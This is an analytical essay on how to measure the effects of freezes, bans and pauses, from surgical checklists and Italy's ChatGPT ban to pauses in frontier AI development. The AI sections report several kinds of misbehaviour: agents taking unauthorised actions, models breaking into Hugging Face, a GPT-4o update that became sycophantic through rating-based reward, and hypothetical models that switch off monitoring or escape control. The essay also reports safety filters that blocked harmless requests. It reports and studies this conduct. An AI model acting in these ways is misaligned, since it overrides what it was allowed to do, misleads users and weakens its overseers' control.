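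Checklists may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, since the confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That rules out the 43% average fall in a group of earlier before-and-after studies, but not a smaller benefit. If the drop from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power takes about 295,000 operations per group by the formula above, almost three times as many as Ontario had.

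Studying a whole province also guards against selecting only the hospitals with good results. In Ontario, complications fell significantly in six hospitals and rose significantly in three. If only the six had published their results, the benefit would have looked consistent. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, also reports mixed results.

A later study from Scotland used a stronger design. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises its analysis of more than five million hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014. The death rate among surgical patients fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, by 0.069 while hospitals were introducing it, and by 0.019 afterwards. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is unlikely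 to explain this. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and any other changes the programme made to surgery at the same time could have produced the same pattern. Urbach and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that researchers could assign checklists to whole hospitals at random, which would separate the checklist's effect from the rest of such a programme.

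## Testing freezes and bans

A freeze has no reviewer, so there is no catch rate to measure. If everyone obeys it, the frozen activity stops, and so does any harm that only this activity can cause. A freeze can therefore look successful on its last day even if the harm later returns or continues by another route, so the evaluator has to check for both.

### Compliance, substitutes and rebound

The evaluator should first check compliance using records of the restricted activity. Suppose a company freezes software changes, and the number reaching live systems falls from 100 a week to 15, all of which have emergency exemptions. The freeze has stopped 85% of the changes but probably a smaller share of the failures, because urgent changes tend to be riskier than routine ones.

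The next step is to look for substitutes. Before the freeze starts, the evaluator can list what people might do instead and plan how to measure each one. Some substitutes are harmless, but others cause the same harm where nobody is measuring it.

The evaluator then counts harm both during the freeze and after it lifts. Suppose an activity normally causes two incidents a week, and a company freezes it for 13 weeks:

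| Period | Incidents expected | Incidents seen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks of the freeze | 26 | 8 | 18 fewer |
| 7 weeks after it lifts | 14 | 30 | 16 more |
| All 20 weeks | 40 | 38 | 2 fewer |

On the last day of the freeze, the company could report that incidents had fallen by 69%. Seven weeks later, the net reduction was two incidents, or 5%. Even that reduction may be due to chance, since a count that averages 40 incidents in 20 weeks will often vary between 28 and 52.

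The company should decide before the freeze how long to keep counting incidents. If the extra incidents were spread evenly over the seven weeks, an evaluator who stopped after three weeks would have found a net reduction of 11 incidents. A sensible rule is to count for a minimum period, fixed in advance, and then continue until the weekly count has settled.

The benefit of a freeze can also appear after it lifts. If the company used the 13 weeks to repair the cause of the incidents, the rate should stay below two a week after the freeze, and most of the reduction in incidents may come in that period.

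### Software change freezes

Many companies freeze software changes around a busy period, such as the end-of-year shopping season, to postpone any failures the changes might cause. The freeze can be worthwhile even if it prevents no failures in the long run, because an outage costs less in a quiet week. Amazon's 90-day reset was different, because changes could continue with extra reviews.

Programmers usually keep working during the freeze, so finished changes pile up. DORA's argument that slow approvals lead to larger and riskier releases applies here too, but published measurements of what happens after a change freeze are scarce. A simple calculation shows what an evaluator should look for. Suppose a team finishes 20 changes a week, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a failure:

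| | Four weekly releases of 20 changes | One release of 80 changes after a four-week freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty changes | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance that a release contains a faulty change | 33% | 80% |
| Expected number of failed releases | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The same number of faulty changes reaches customers with or without the freeze. But the freeze more than doubles the share of releases that fail, while cutting the number of failed releases by 40%. The team could therefore make the freeze look harmful by reporting the share, or useful by reporting the number.

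A better measure is the total harm, such as hours of lost service, from the start of the freeze until the whole backlog is released. This total could be higher with a freeze. If the large release fails, engineers must search 80 changes for the cause, and undoing the release also removes the good changes.

A company with many services could measure the effect of batch size directly. When the freeze ends, it would randomly assign half of the services to release their backlog at once and the other half to release it in weekly portions.

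### Italy's ChatGPT ban and programmers' output

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 lasted four weeks. OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy and restored it on 28 April after responding to the regulator's privacy concerns. The ban was sudden and applied to one country, so it appealed to economists who wanted to know how much programmers relied on the tool.

The studies reach different answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky published their first version within three weeks of the ban's start and replaced it the following year with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Both versions and *Beyond Code* use public activity on GitHub.

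| Study | Programmers | Comparison countries | Time covered after the ban began | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | More than 8,000 | Austria, France | 5 working days | Chance of releasing software down about 50% for two days among those who listed an organisation, then no clear effect |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | More than 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days | No clear overall effect; less experienced users about 10% more likely to produce something |
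| *Beyond Code* | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 4 weeks of the ban and 4 weeks after it | Down 6.4% during the ban; novices down 15.2% |

The 50% drop is the most striking result, but the evidence for it is the weakest. For those two days, the first version tested four measures of activity in two groups of users, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant. If the ban had no effect, eight independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. In the 2024 version, Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for the number of tests, and some of the gains among less experienced users remained significant.

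The disagreement about beginners is harder to explain. The length of the study doesn't fully explain it, because *Beyond Code* found a 7.9% drop across all users in the first week. The studies also define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted every account opened in 2017 or later as less experienced, about half of their users, while the novices in *Beyond Code* are the newest quarter. The comparison countries differ too. Nobody has shown that either difference reverses the result, so it remains unclear whether the ban helped or hindered beginners.

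*Beyond Code* better shows how long the effect lasted because it follows the same people after the ban. The drop was significant in the first week, small in the second and third, and about 7% in the fourth, though the evidence for the fourth-week drop is weaker. In the four weeks after the ban, output was 0.7% below its earlier level, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% below to 5% above.

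That interval shows no sign of a rebound. To make up for a 6.4% loss within four weeks, programmers would have had to produce 6.4% more than usual, which is outside the interval. The work therefore seems to have been lost and not just postponed, at least on public projects. The evidence is not conclusive, because the true loss could have been as small as 2%, and the study could have missed a rebound of that size.

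Reviews, bug reports and discussions did rise after the ban, to 9.6% above their earlier level, although they hadn't fallen significantly during it. *Beyond Code* suggests that programmers used some of the time ChatGPT saved them to help others.

### Workarounds during the Italian ban

Italians looked for ways around the block almost at once. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky expected it to be without the ban, and over the week it averaged 21 points higher. Ordinary use of the anonymity network Tor hardly changed, but use of its "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by nearly 10%. These figures show that people tried to evade the ban, but they don't measure how many reached ChatGPT.

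To check whether workarounds had hidden part of the ban's effect on output, *Beyond Code* repeated its four-week analysis using only the first week, when it assumed few people would have had a VPN. The results were similar, but the search figures peaked on the first working day, which weakens this check.

Programmers could also have switched to another AI tool, such as GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type and remained available in Italy. If many had switched to Copilot, the ban should have reduced output less in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in those languages and by 8.5% in projects written in others. *Beyond Code* describes the two figures as similar and reports no evidence of substantial switching. The gap is well within the margin of error, but that margin is too wide to rule out a moderate amount of switching.

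The two teams even disagree about which substitutes were available during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, while *Beyond Code* gives later European launch dates for both and concludes that nobody in Italy could have switched to them. An evaluator can avoid such disputes by testing access to each substitute from inside the affected country while the ban lasts.

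A test of whether the ban helped would start with the changes OpenAI made to get it lifted, because they could have protected personal data long after the four weeks ended.

### Waymo's freeway pause: compared with what?

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the order didn't require.

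If Waymo complies with the freeze, its driverless cars can't enter any freeway construction sites, so the freeze is certain to succeed by that measure. Whether it also reduces injuries depends on how safe the cars were on freeways and how passengers travel instead.

Waymo's safety record seems at first to suggest that the freeze will do harm. Waymo reports that its driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* supports the claim of a lower crash rate. The institute, which US insurers fund, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

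But the 82% doesn't apply to freeways. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers excludes freeways, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Human drivers also have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, so Waymo's cars would need a lower crash rate there to keep the same advantage.

The table shows how much depends on the missing figure. It uses two invented numbers, 10 million miles of trips affected by the freeze and one injury crash per million freeway miles for human drivers. For Waymo's cars on city streets, it uses the company's own rate of 0.67.

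| What replaces the freeway trips | If Waymo's freeway crash rate is 82% below humans' | If it is double humans' |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers on freeways | 8.2 more injury crashes | 10 fewer |
| Waymo's cars on city streets | 4.9 more | 13.3 fewer |
| Nothing, because people stay at home | 1.8 fewer | 20 fewer |

If the 82% figure holds for Waymo's cars on freeways, the freeze increases injuries unless people give up those trips. If the cars are twice as dangerous as human drivers there, the freeze prevents injuries however people travel instead. An evaluator would therefore need the cars' crash rate on freeways alone and a survey of how former freeway passengers now travel.

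A rough answer on crash rates wouldn't take long. If human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, Waymo would need to drive three to four million freeway miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better. But an average could hide the danger that worried the DMV. Construction workers stand in the road behind cones, and a car that is excellent in ordinary traffic but sometimes drives through the cones could have a low crash rate for years before it kills several people at once. That danger would justify a narrower restriction, for example on freeways with active closures, and an evaluator should compare the full freeze with both that option and no freeze.

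### Testing the repair before lifting the freeze

The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. According to Technopolis News, the DMV noted that cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed incidents on 18 May 2026. Those earlier measures may still have reduced the share of closures that cars entered among those they encountered, but nobody has published that share for before or after the measures.

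Waymo can collect this evidence during the freeze. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the order covers driverless operation and testing, but that tests with trained specialists will continue. Suppose the cars used to enter one in every 1,000 closures they approached. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, they would need to handle about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake or a specialist stepping in. Staged closures on a test track could provide many of these, but they would have to include the layouts that the cars mishandled before.

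Waymo may have been cautious in extending its freeway pause beyond California, but this made the effect of the freeze harder to measure. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. If the pause had applied only in California, researchers could have used those three cities to see what happened to trips and crashes where freeway rides continued. The eight areas that never had freeway rides can still serve as a comparison for changes on city streets, such as a rise in Waymo trips.

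### Trading halts and the rush before a freeze

Waymo's passengers didn't know that a freeze was coming. When people know about a freeze in advance, they may hurry to act before it starts, so the freeze can cause some of the activity it was meant to stop.

Stock exchanges have long dealt with this problem because many halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes. The halt gives investors time to absorb the news and find buyers. But an investor who fears being unable to sell has a reason to sell before the halt begins, and that selling pushes prices closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

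China's regulator suspended a rule that halted stock trading after large price moves when it had been in force for only four trading days in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index fell by 5%, then reached 7% within minutes of reopening. It hit both limits again on 7 January, and the trading day lasted less than half an hour, including the 15-minute halt.

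The rapid falls after each reopening are consistent with the magnet effect. The two thresholds were close together, so anyone who still held shares after the first halt had little time to sell before the second. But share prices were also falling for other reasons, and halts occur only on days of unusually heavy selling. Data from two such days isn't enough to separate the rule's effect from that of the panic that triggered the halts.

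A better test would compare selling just before a halt with selling after an equally large fall in a market where no halt was near. The researcher would also need to check whether investors sold related assets on exchanges that stayed open, since a halt on one exchange can shift the selling to another.

### Automatic halts for groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to AI agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that groups of agents may behave harmfully in ways that nobody could predict by testing each agent alone. They propose running such groups in controlled markets, with rules designed to prevent runaway dynamics. One of those rules could be an automatic halt. Aiersilan and Savitt's simulated market already had such a halt, which they called a "circuit breaker", the usual name for a trading halt.

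Their simulation couldn't show a magnet effect, because its agents followed fixed strategies and had no way to hurry before a freeze. Agents built on language models might show one. In the *agent-risk* experiments, agents that knew about a stopping gate triggered it more often than agents that didn't, though their longer prompt may have been the cause. To test a halt for this effect, an evaluator could tell a random half of the groups where the threshold is, then compare how many risky actions the two halves take as they approach it.

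A freeze on AI agents is also harder to enforce than a trading halt on an exchange, which can stop every trade in its own system. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that a single organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where there is no central authority. One organisation can stop every agent itself only in the first case. In a drill, the evaluator would trigger the halt and count the actions that still take effect afterwards, grouped by the organisation that runs each agent. If one company's agents stop while its competitors' agents take over the same trades, the halt has moved the activity without reducing it.

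Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. For example, an agent might have withdrawn money from one account but not yet paid it into another. The evaluator can look for such damage by halting agents at random moments in a test environment and inspecting what they leave behind.

The restart needs its own test, because every halted agent may resume at the same moment with a backlog of work. The evaluator could restart all the agents at once in half of the groups and a few at a time in the other half, then measure the harm in each group until activity returns to normal. If most of the harm occurs in the first minutes after a simultaneous restart, a staggered restart may prevent more of it than a longer halt would.

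## Estimating what a pause in AI development changes

A company can measure the effect of halting its test agents by halting half of them and letting the rest continue. But if Anthropic delays a model, nobody can observe what would have happened had it trained the model on schedule. Its rivals are a poor comparison group because they may react to the delay, by speeding up to take the lead or by slowing down too.

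Anthropic's own past is also a poor comparison. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the nonprofit METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an earlier trend would have continued. Estimates of what a pause changes come from forecasting models instead, and depend heavily on assumptions.

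### The 2023 proposal and the pauses of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to step in if the labs didn't act quickly. Neither the labs nor governments adopted the pause, so the rapid progress since then isn't evidence about whether a pause would have worked.

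The objections from that time are still useful to an evaluator. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that the US government couldn't verify compliance and would have to rely on companies' own reports, because violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), objects that nobody could say what the time gained from a pause was for. He writes that the models of 2023 were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone much, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them.

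Some companies paused parts of their work in 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its agents took unauthorised actions, and that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic describes a narrower pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which says the company paused "higher-risk" environments for reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. An evaluator who recorded Anthropic's pause as several weeks without training would overstate it.

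Anthropic announced two further measures on 30 November 2026. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress fell short. Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, the work of making a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend.

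The other measure is the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei proposes legislating a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which speed up the research further.

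### Why a 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days

During a waiting period, researchers keep working with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them.

Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the model before it. During a 60-day wait, researchers do 60 days of work at the old speed. With the new model, they would have done the same work in 40 days. The wait has therefore cost them 20 days, and six models in a row would cost 120 days. In general, for a wait of *w* days and a speed-up of *s*:

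**days lost per model = w × (1 − 1/s)**

With a 14-day wait, the loss is just under five days per model, or 28 days over six models. With a 60-day wait, the loss would be 10 days per model if each model made research only 1.2 times as fast, and 30 days if each one doubled the speed. The loss can't exceed the length of the wait, however large the speed-up.

The total loss depends mainly on how much AI speeds up research overall, and less on the number of models. Six steps that each multiply research speed by 1.5 make research about 11 times as fast, with a total loss of 120 days. If the company reached the same speed in three larger steps, it would wait three times instead of six but still lose 100 days. With 12 smaller steps, it would lose 132 days.

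This calculation leaves out several things:

- Companies keep adding computing power during the delay. Progress that depends on new chips rather than faster research loses no time, which makes the true delay shorter.
- Researchers can plan experiments during the wait and run them as soon as it ends, so part of the lost progress may return in a rebound.
- Every company has to wait. If only one does, a rival may reach the dangerous capability on the original date.
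- Each model has to be clearly new. A company might avoid some waits by calling a large improvement an update.

It also assumes that a new model speeds up all research equally. If AI writes code faster but people still have to decide which experiments are worthwhile, each new model may speed up research much less than it speeds up coding.

### Two estimates from one forecasting model

Two groups published estimates within days of Amodei's essay. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gave its figures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Gould and Bostock (2026) gave theirs in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the table, the superintelligence figures are Gould and Bostock's, and the rest are Lifland's medians.

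| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts 6 weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
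| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The 2 to 3 days and the 126 days are compatible because they are delays to different milestones under different conditions. The first figure is for a single late start, after which the company carries on as before, and the second is for a rule that applies repeatedly while AI speeds up its own development. Each successive wait adds to the delay, so a milestone that takes more generations of models to reach moves back further.

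Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay, 2 to 3 days, is surprisingly small. By the toy calculation, a six-week delay to a model that speeds up research 1.5-fold would set research back 14 days. But Lifland assumes that research and development continue during the delay. Methods can improve in that time, so a run that starts in January may produce a better model than one that started in November. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. The figure covers only the late start, not the effect of Anthropic moving 100 people to other work.

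Gould and Bostock say a waiting period has a small effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The effect is small in the toy calculation for the same basic reason. Their figure of 126 days is close to the toy calculation's 120, but partly by luck, since different assumptions about the speed-up would give anything from 60 to 180. In their results, a 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day wait but causes only 3.4 times the delay. This is probably because a long wait slows progress itself, so each extra day withholds a smaller improvement from researchers.

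The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model. If that model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### How the forecasting model works

The model simulates a loop in which AI helps researchers make progress, that progress produces better AI, and the better AI speeds up the next round of research. To test a waiting period, the forecasters run the simulation with and without a rule that keeps the newest AI out of research, then compare the milestone dates.

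The result depends on four main inputs:

- How much AI speeds up research today. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress is about twice its historical rate and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.
- How far AI is from automating programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate the speed that AI adds to engineers' work. If engineers are now 1.5 times as fast, the added speed is 0.5. One doubling would make them twice as fast and another three times as fast.
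- How quickly AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and interpret their results.
- How much computing power companies have. The model uses a fixed growth rate of about 180% a year, which doesn't respond to AI progress.

These estimates are all uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. In *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a contributor to the web forum LessWrong changed an assumption about research taste. The new assumption is that AI improves slowly at judging whether a good test score will turn into real value, because researchers find that skill hard to measure and therefore hard to train. This change moved the forecast for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

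That shift of 20 months is almost five times as long as the 126-day delay. The estimate of the delay still has some value, because the forecasters compare two runs with the same assumptions and some errors cancel out. If the forecast date is a year too early both with and without the wait, the difference between the two dates may still be right. In the toy calculation, the forecast date doesn't affect the delay. But an error in the speed-up doesn't cancel out, because the speed-up determines how much researchers lose when they can't use the newest model.

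The forecasters' views have also changed quickly. In August 2026 the most bullish of them put the chance of fully automated AI research before 2029 at 50%. By November, after METR's estimate, all of them expected it in 2027. They published that update in a hurry and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Lifland describes the later figures for the waiting period as medians of wide distributions, and calls it generous to assume that the rule would apply to every small improvement from January 2027.

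The model is probably more useful for ranking measures than for predicting dates. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the runaway phase of AI progress by a year. That is about three times the effect of a 60-day wait, though the two estimates may not use quite the same endpoint. The ranking also depends on the time horizon. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a cap to slow research immediately and a waiting period to have more effect in the long run, and they would ideally combine the two.

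### The dispute over whether the time is enough

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading US developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. He is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back relative to its competitors. Lifland estimates that dangerous AI arrives 2 to 3 days later. Both can be right, since a company may give up much of its lead without much changing when dangerous AI arrives.

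In September, Amodei wrote that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that companies used the time for alignment. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide that much time. By their estimate, a 60-day wait provides about a third of a year and Anthropic's 14-day wait about a tenth. The comparison is slightly unfair to Amodei, because the waiting period is only one of his proposals. He also proposes that governments block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, and nobody can say how long such blocks would last.

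Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is more critical and uses simpler arithmetic. He calculates that the waits add 84 days if AI is six generations away from escaping control and all progress stops during each 14-day wait. He presents both assumptions as optimistic, and the second certainly is. With the 1.5-fold speed-up, the same six waits add only 28 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems whatever its rivals do, and he objects that it won't adopt the 60- to 90-day wait on its own.

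Lifland is more positive about the waiting period, including as practice for a longer one, but thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. The US lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming as slowly as the race allows if the talks fail. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the world would lose great benefits, and that he believes companies can build AI safely.

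The two sides disagree about how much safety work remains and how other countries would respond, so better estimates of the delay wouldn't settle this argument. If alignment needs a decade of research, neither six weeks nor two years is enough. But if each security fix or alignment improvement lowers the risk a little, a delay of a few weeks at the right moment could be worthwhile. Lifland's case for many years and Amodei's case for one or two both rest on judgement.

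An economist's model illustrates why days of delay are a poor measure of safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower, without delaying new capabilities. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

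Those percentages aren't forecasts, because Gan chose the starting risks and assumed how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured. If safety research needs calendar time more than computing power, for example because an experiment has to run for months, slowing down would help more than the model implies. But the result is a good reason to ask how a company used a pause as well as how long it lasted.

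### Measuring how a company used a pause

An evaluator can check whether the company kept to the pause and what it did in the meantime, but can't observe the pause's effect on when superintelligence arrives.

A waiting period needs a start date that the company can't move afterwards. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers give an auditor a hash of each saved version of a model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. For a set number of days afterwards, the company could use that version only for safety testing. This rule would be easier to check than Anthropic's, which forbids only research aimed at improving future models. Under Anthropic's rule, an auditor who found an engineer using the new model to repair a data pipeline would have to work out what the data was for.

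The fingerprint shows which version existed on which day, but not what the company used it for. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor also needs verified records of how the company spends all its computing power, because the company could otherwise run the forbidden research on machines that nobody monitors. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. With that access, they could report how many hours the new model ran for each purpose during the wait, along with any exemptions.

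The estimate also needs a record of which tests the company ran. AI companies test new models anyway, so the benefit of a wait is limited to tests that they would otherwise have skipped or finished after researchers started using the model. The company could publish its test plan before the wait and mark which tests are new, and the evaluators could confirm afterwards which ones it completed.

Anthropic's pause in the summer of 2026 left a partial record of this kind. While the higher-risk training environments were closed, the company built a classifier to monitor what models do in them. It then reopened most of the training but kept some environments closed until staff could review them by hand or an updated classifier was ready. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic used the time for safety work. The evidence would be stronger with counts of the environments it closed, the environments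 it changed before reopening them, and the violations the classifier has caught since.

Other safety work from that period may not have depended on the pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Such criteria are a good way to tie a pause to a result instead of a date. According to Nolan, the engineers began moving in April, before the July disclosures that preceded the training pause, so an evaluator shouldn't credit the pause with all of their work.

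The company should record the day testers find each problem. Suppose they find ten serious problems in a 14-day wait. If nine appeared in the first five days, another week might reveal few more. If four appeared in the last three days, the wait was probably too short. annawang expects some faults, such as those that involve long tasks, memory or large groups of agents, to take longer to appear as models improve.

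Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes gathering more evidence by requiring companies to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Millions of users would probably find problems that a test team had missed, but they would also be exposed to those problems. The plan also conflicts with Anthropic's current hold on general releases of new frontier models.

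A wait in which testers find nothing is hard to interpret, because either the model has no serious faults or the tests can't detect them. A version of the seeded test can help show which is true. The company would train a few small models with known faults, such as a tendency to switch off monitoring, and mix them with the ordinary models it gives its testers. If the testers find only two of ten planted faults in 14 days, a clean result for the new model is weak evidence that it has no serious faults.

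Finally, the evaluator should check whether any finding changed a decision, such as by leading the company to retrain the model, restrict its use, fix a security weakness or extend the wait. Anthropic's promise to extend the pretraining delay if safety progress falls short is testable only if the company decides before January what would count as enough progress. Otherwise it can start training on the planned date and call whatever it has achieved sufficient. The evaluator should also ask whether each change would have happened without the pause. If staff had already scheduled the change, that is some evidence that it would have.

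A company could measure the most important number in the toy calculation, the speed-up from each new model. When the 14 days end, it could give the new model to a random half of its research teams and have the others wait another two weeks. If the teams with the new model finished comparable experiments 1.5 times as fast, the evaluator could use that figure instead of a guess. The comparison would miss gains that take months to appear, and the teams with the new model would have to avoid sharing results it produced with the teams still waiting.

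## Judging approvals to release a model

Once testing ends, someone has to decide whether the company may release the model. A company that finishes six models a year makes only six of these decisions, which is too few to estimate the gate's catch rate. It also never learns how some of them would have turned out.

### Two errors, one of them invisible

The reviewer at a release gate can release a harmful model or hold back a harmless one. Somebody may notice if a released model does harm, but nobody finds out what a model would have done if the company holds it back. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Banks have the same problem with loans, because they learn which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

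Suppose a company considers 20 models, releases 16 and holds back 4. Two of the released models cause serious harm. The company then knows that 2 of its 16 approvals were mistakes, but its catch rate depends on the four models nobody used:

| If the four held models were | Catch rate | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 14 |
| All harmless | 0 of 2 | 4 of 18 (22%) |

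The same record could therefore come from a useful gate or from one that stopped only good models. Waiting for more releases doesn't help, because each model the company holds back adds another unknown outcome.

Filters inside a released model give a rare chance to observe the second error, because the company can loosen them and see what happens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a model that launched in June with filters that passed queries on risky topics to a weaker model. The filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce these mistakes, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

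A few months without a rise in misuse afterwards would be only weak evidence that most of the old blocks were unnecessary, because attempts to build a biological weapon are rare and hard to spot. Anthropic could learn more by having biologists judge a sample of the requests that the old filters would have blocked.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, passed OpenAI's release gate but stayed in use for only a few days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

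OpenAI had checked the update in several ways:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |
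| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |

None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and the user trial was a poor check on this particular update. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training, and it believes this helped make the model too agreeable. The trial counted the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in it, and its sycophancy could easily look like an improvement.

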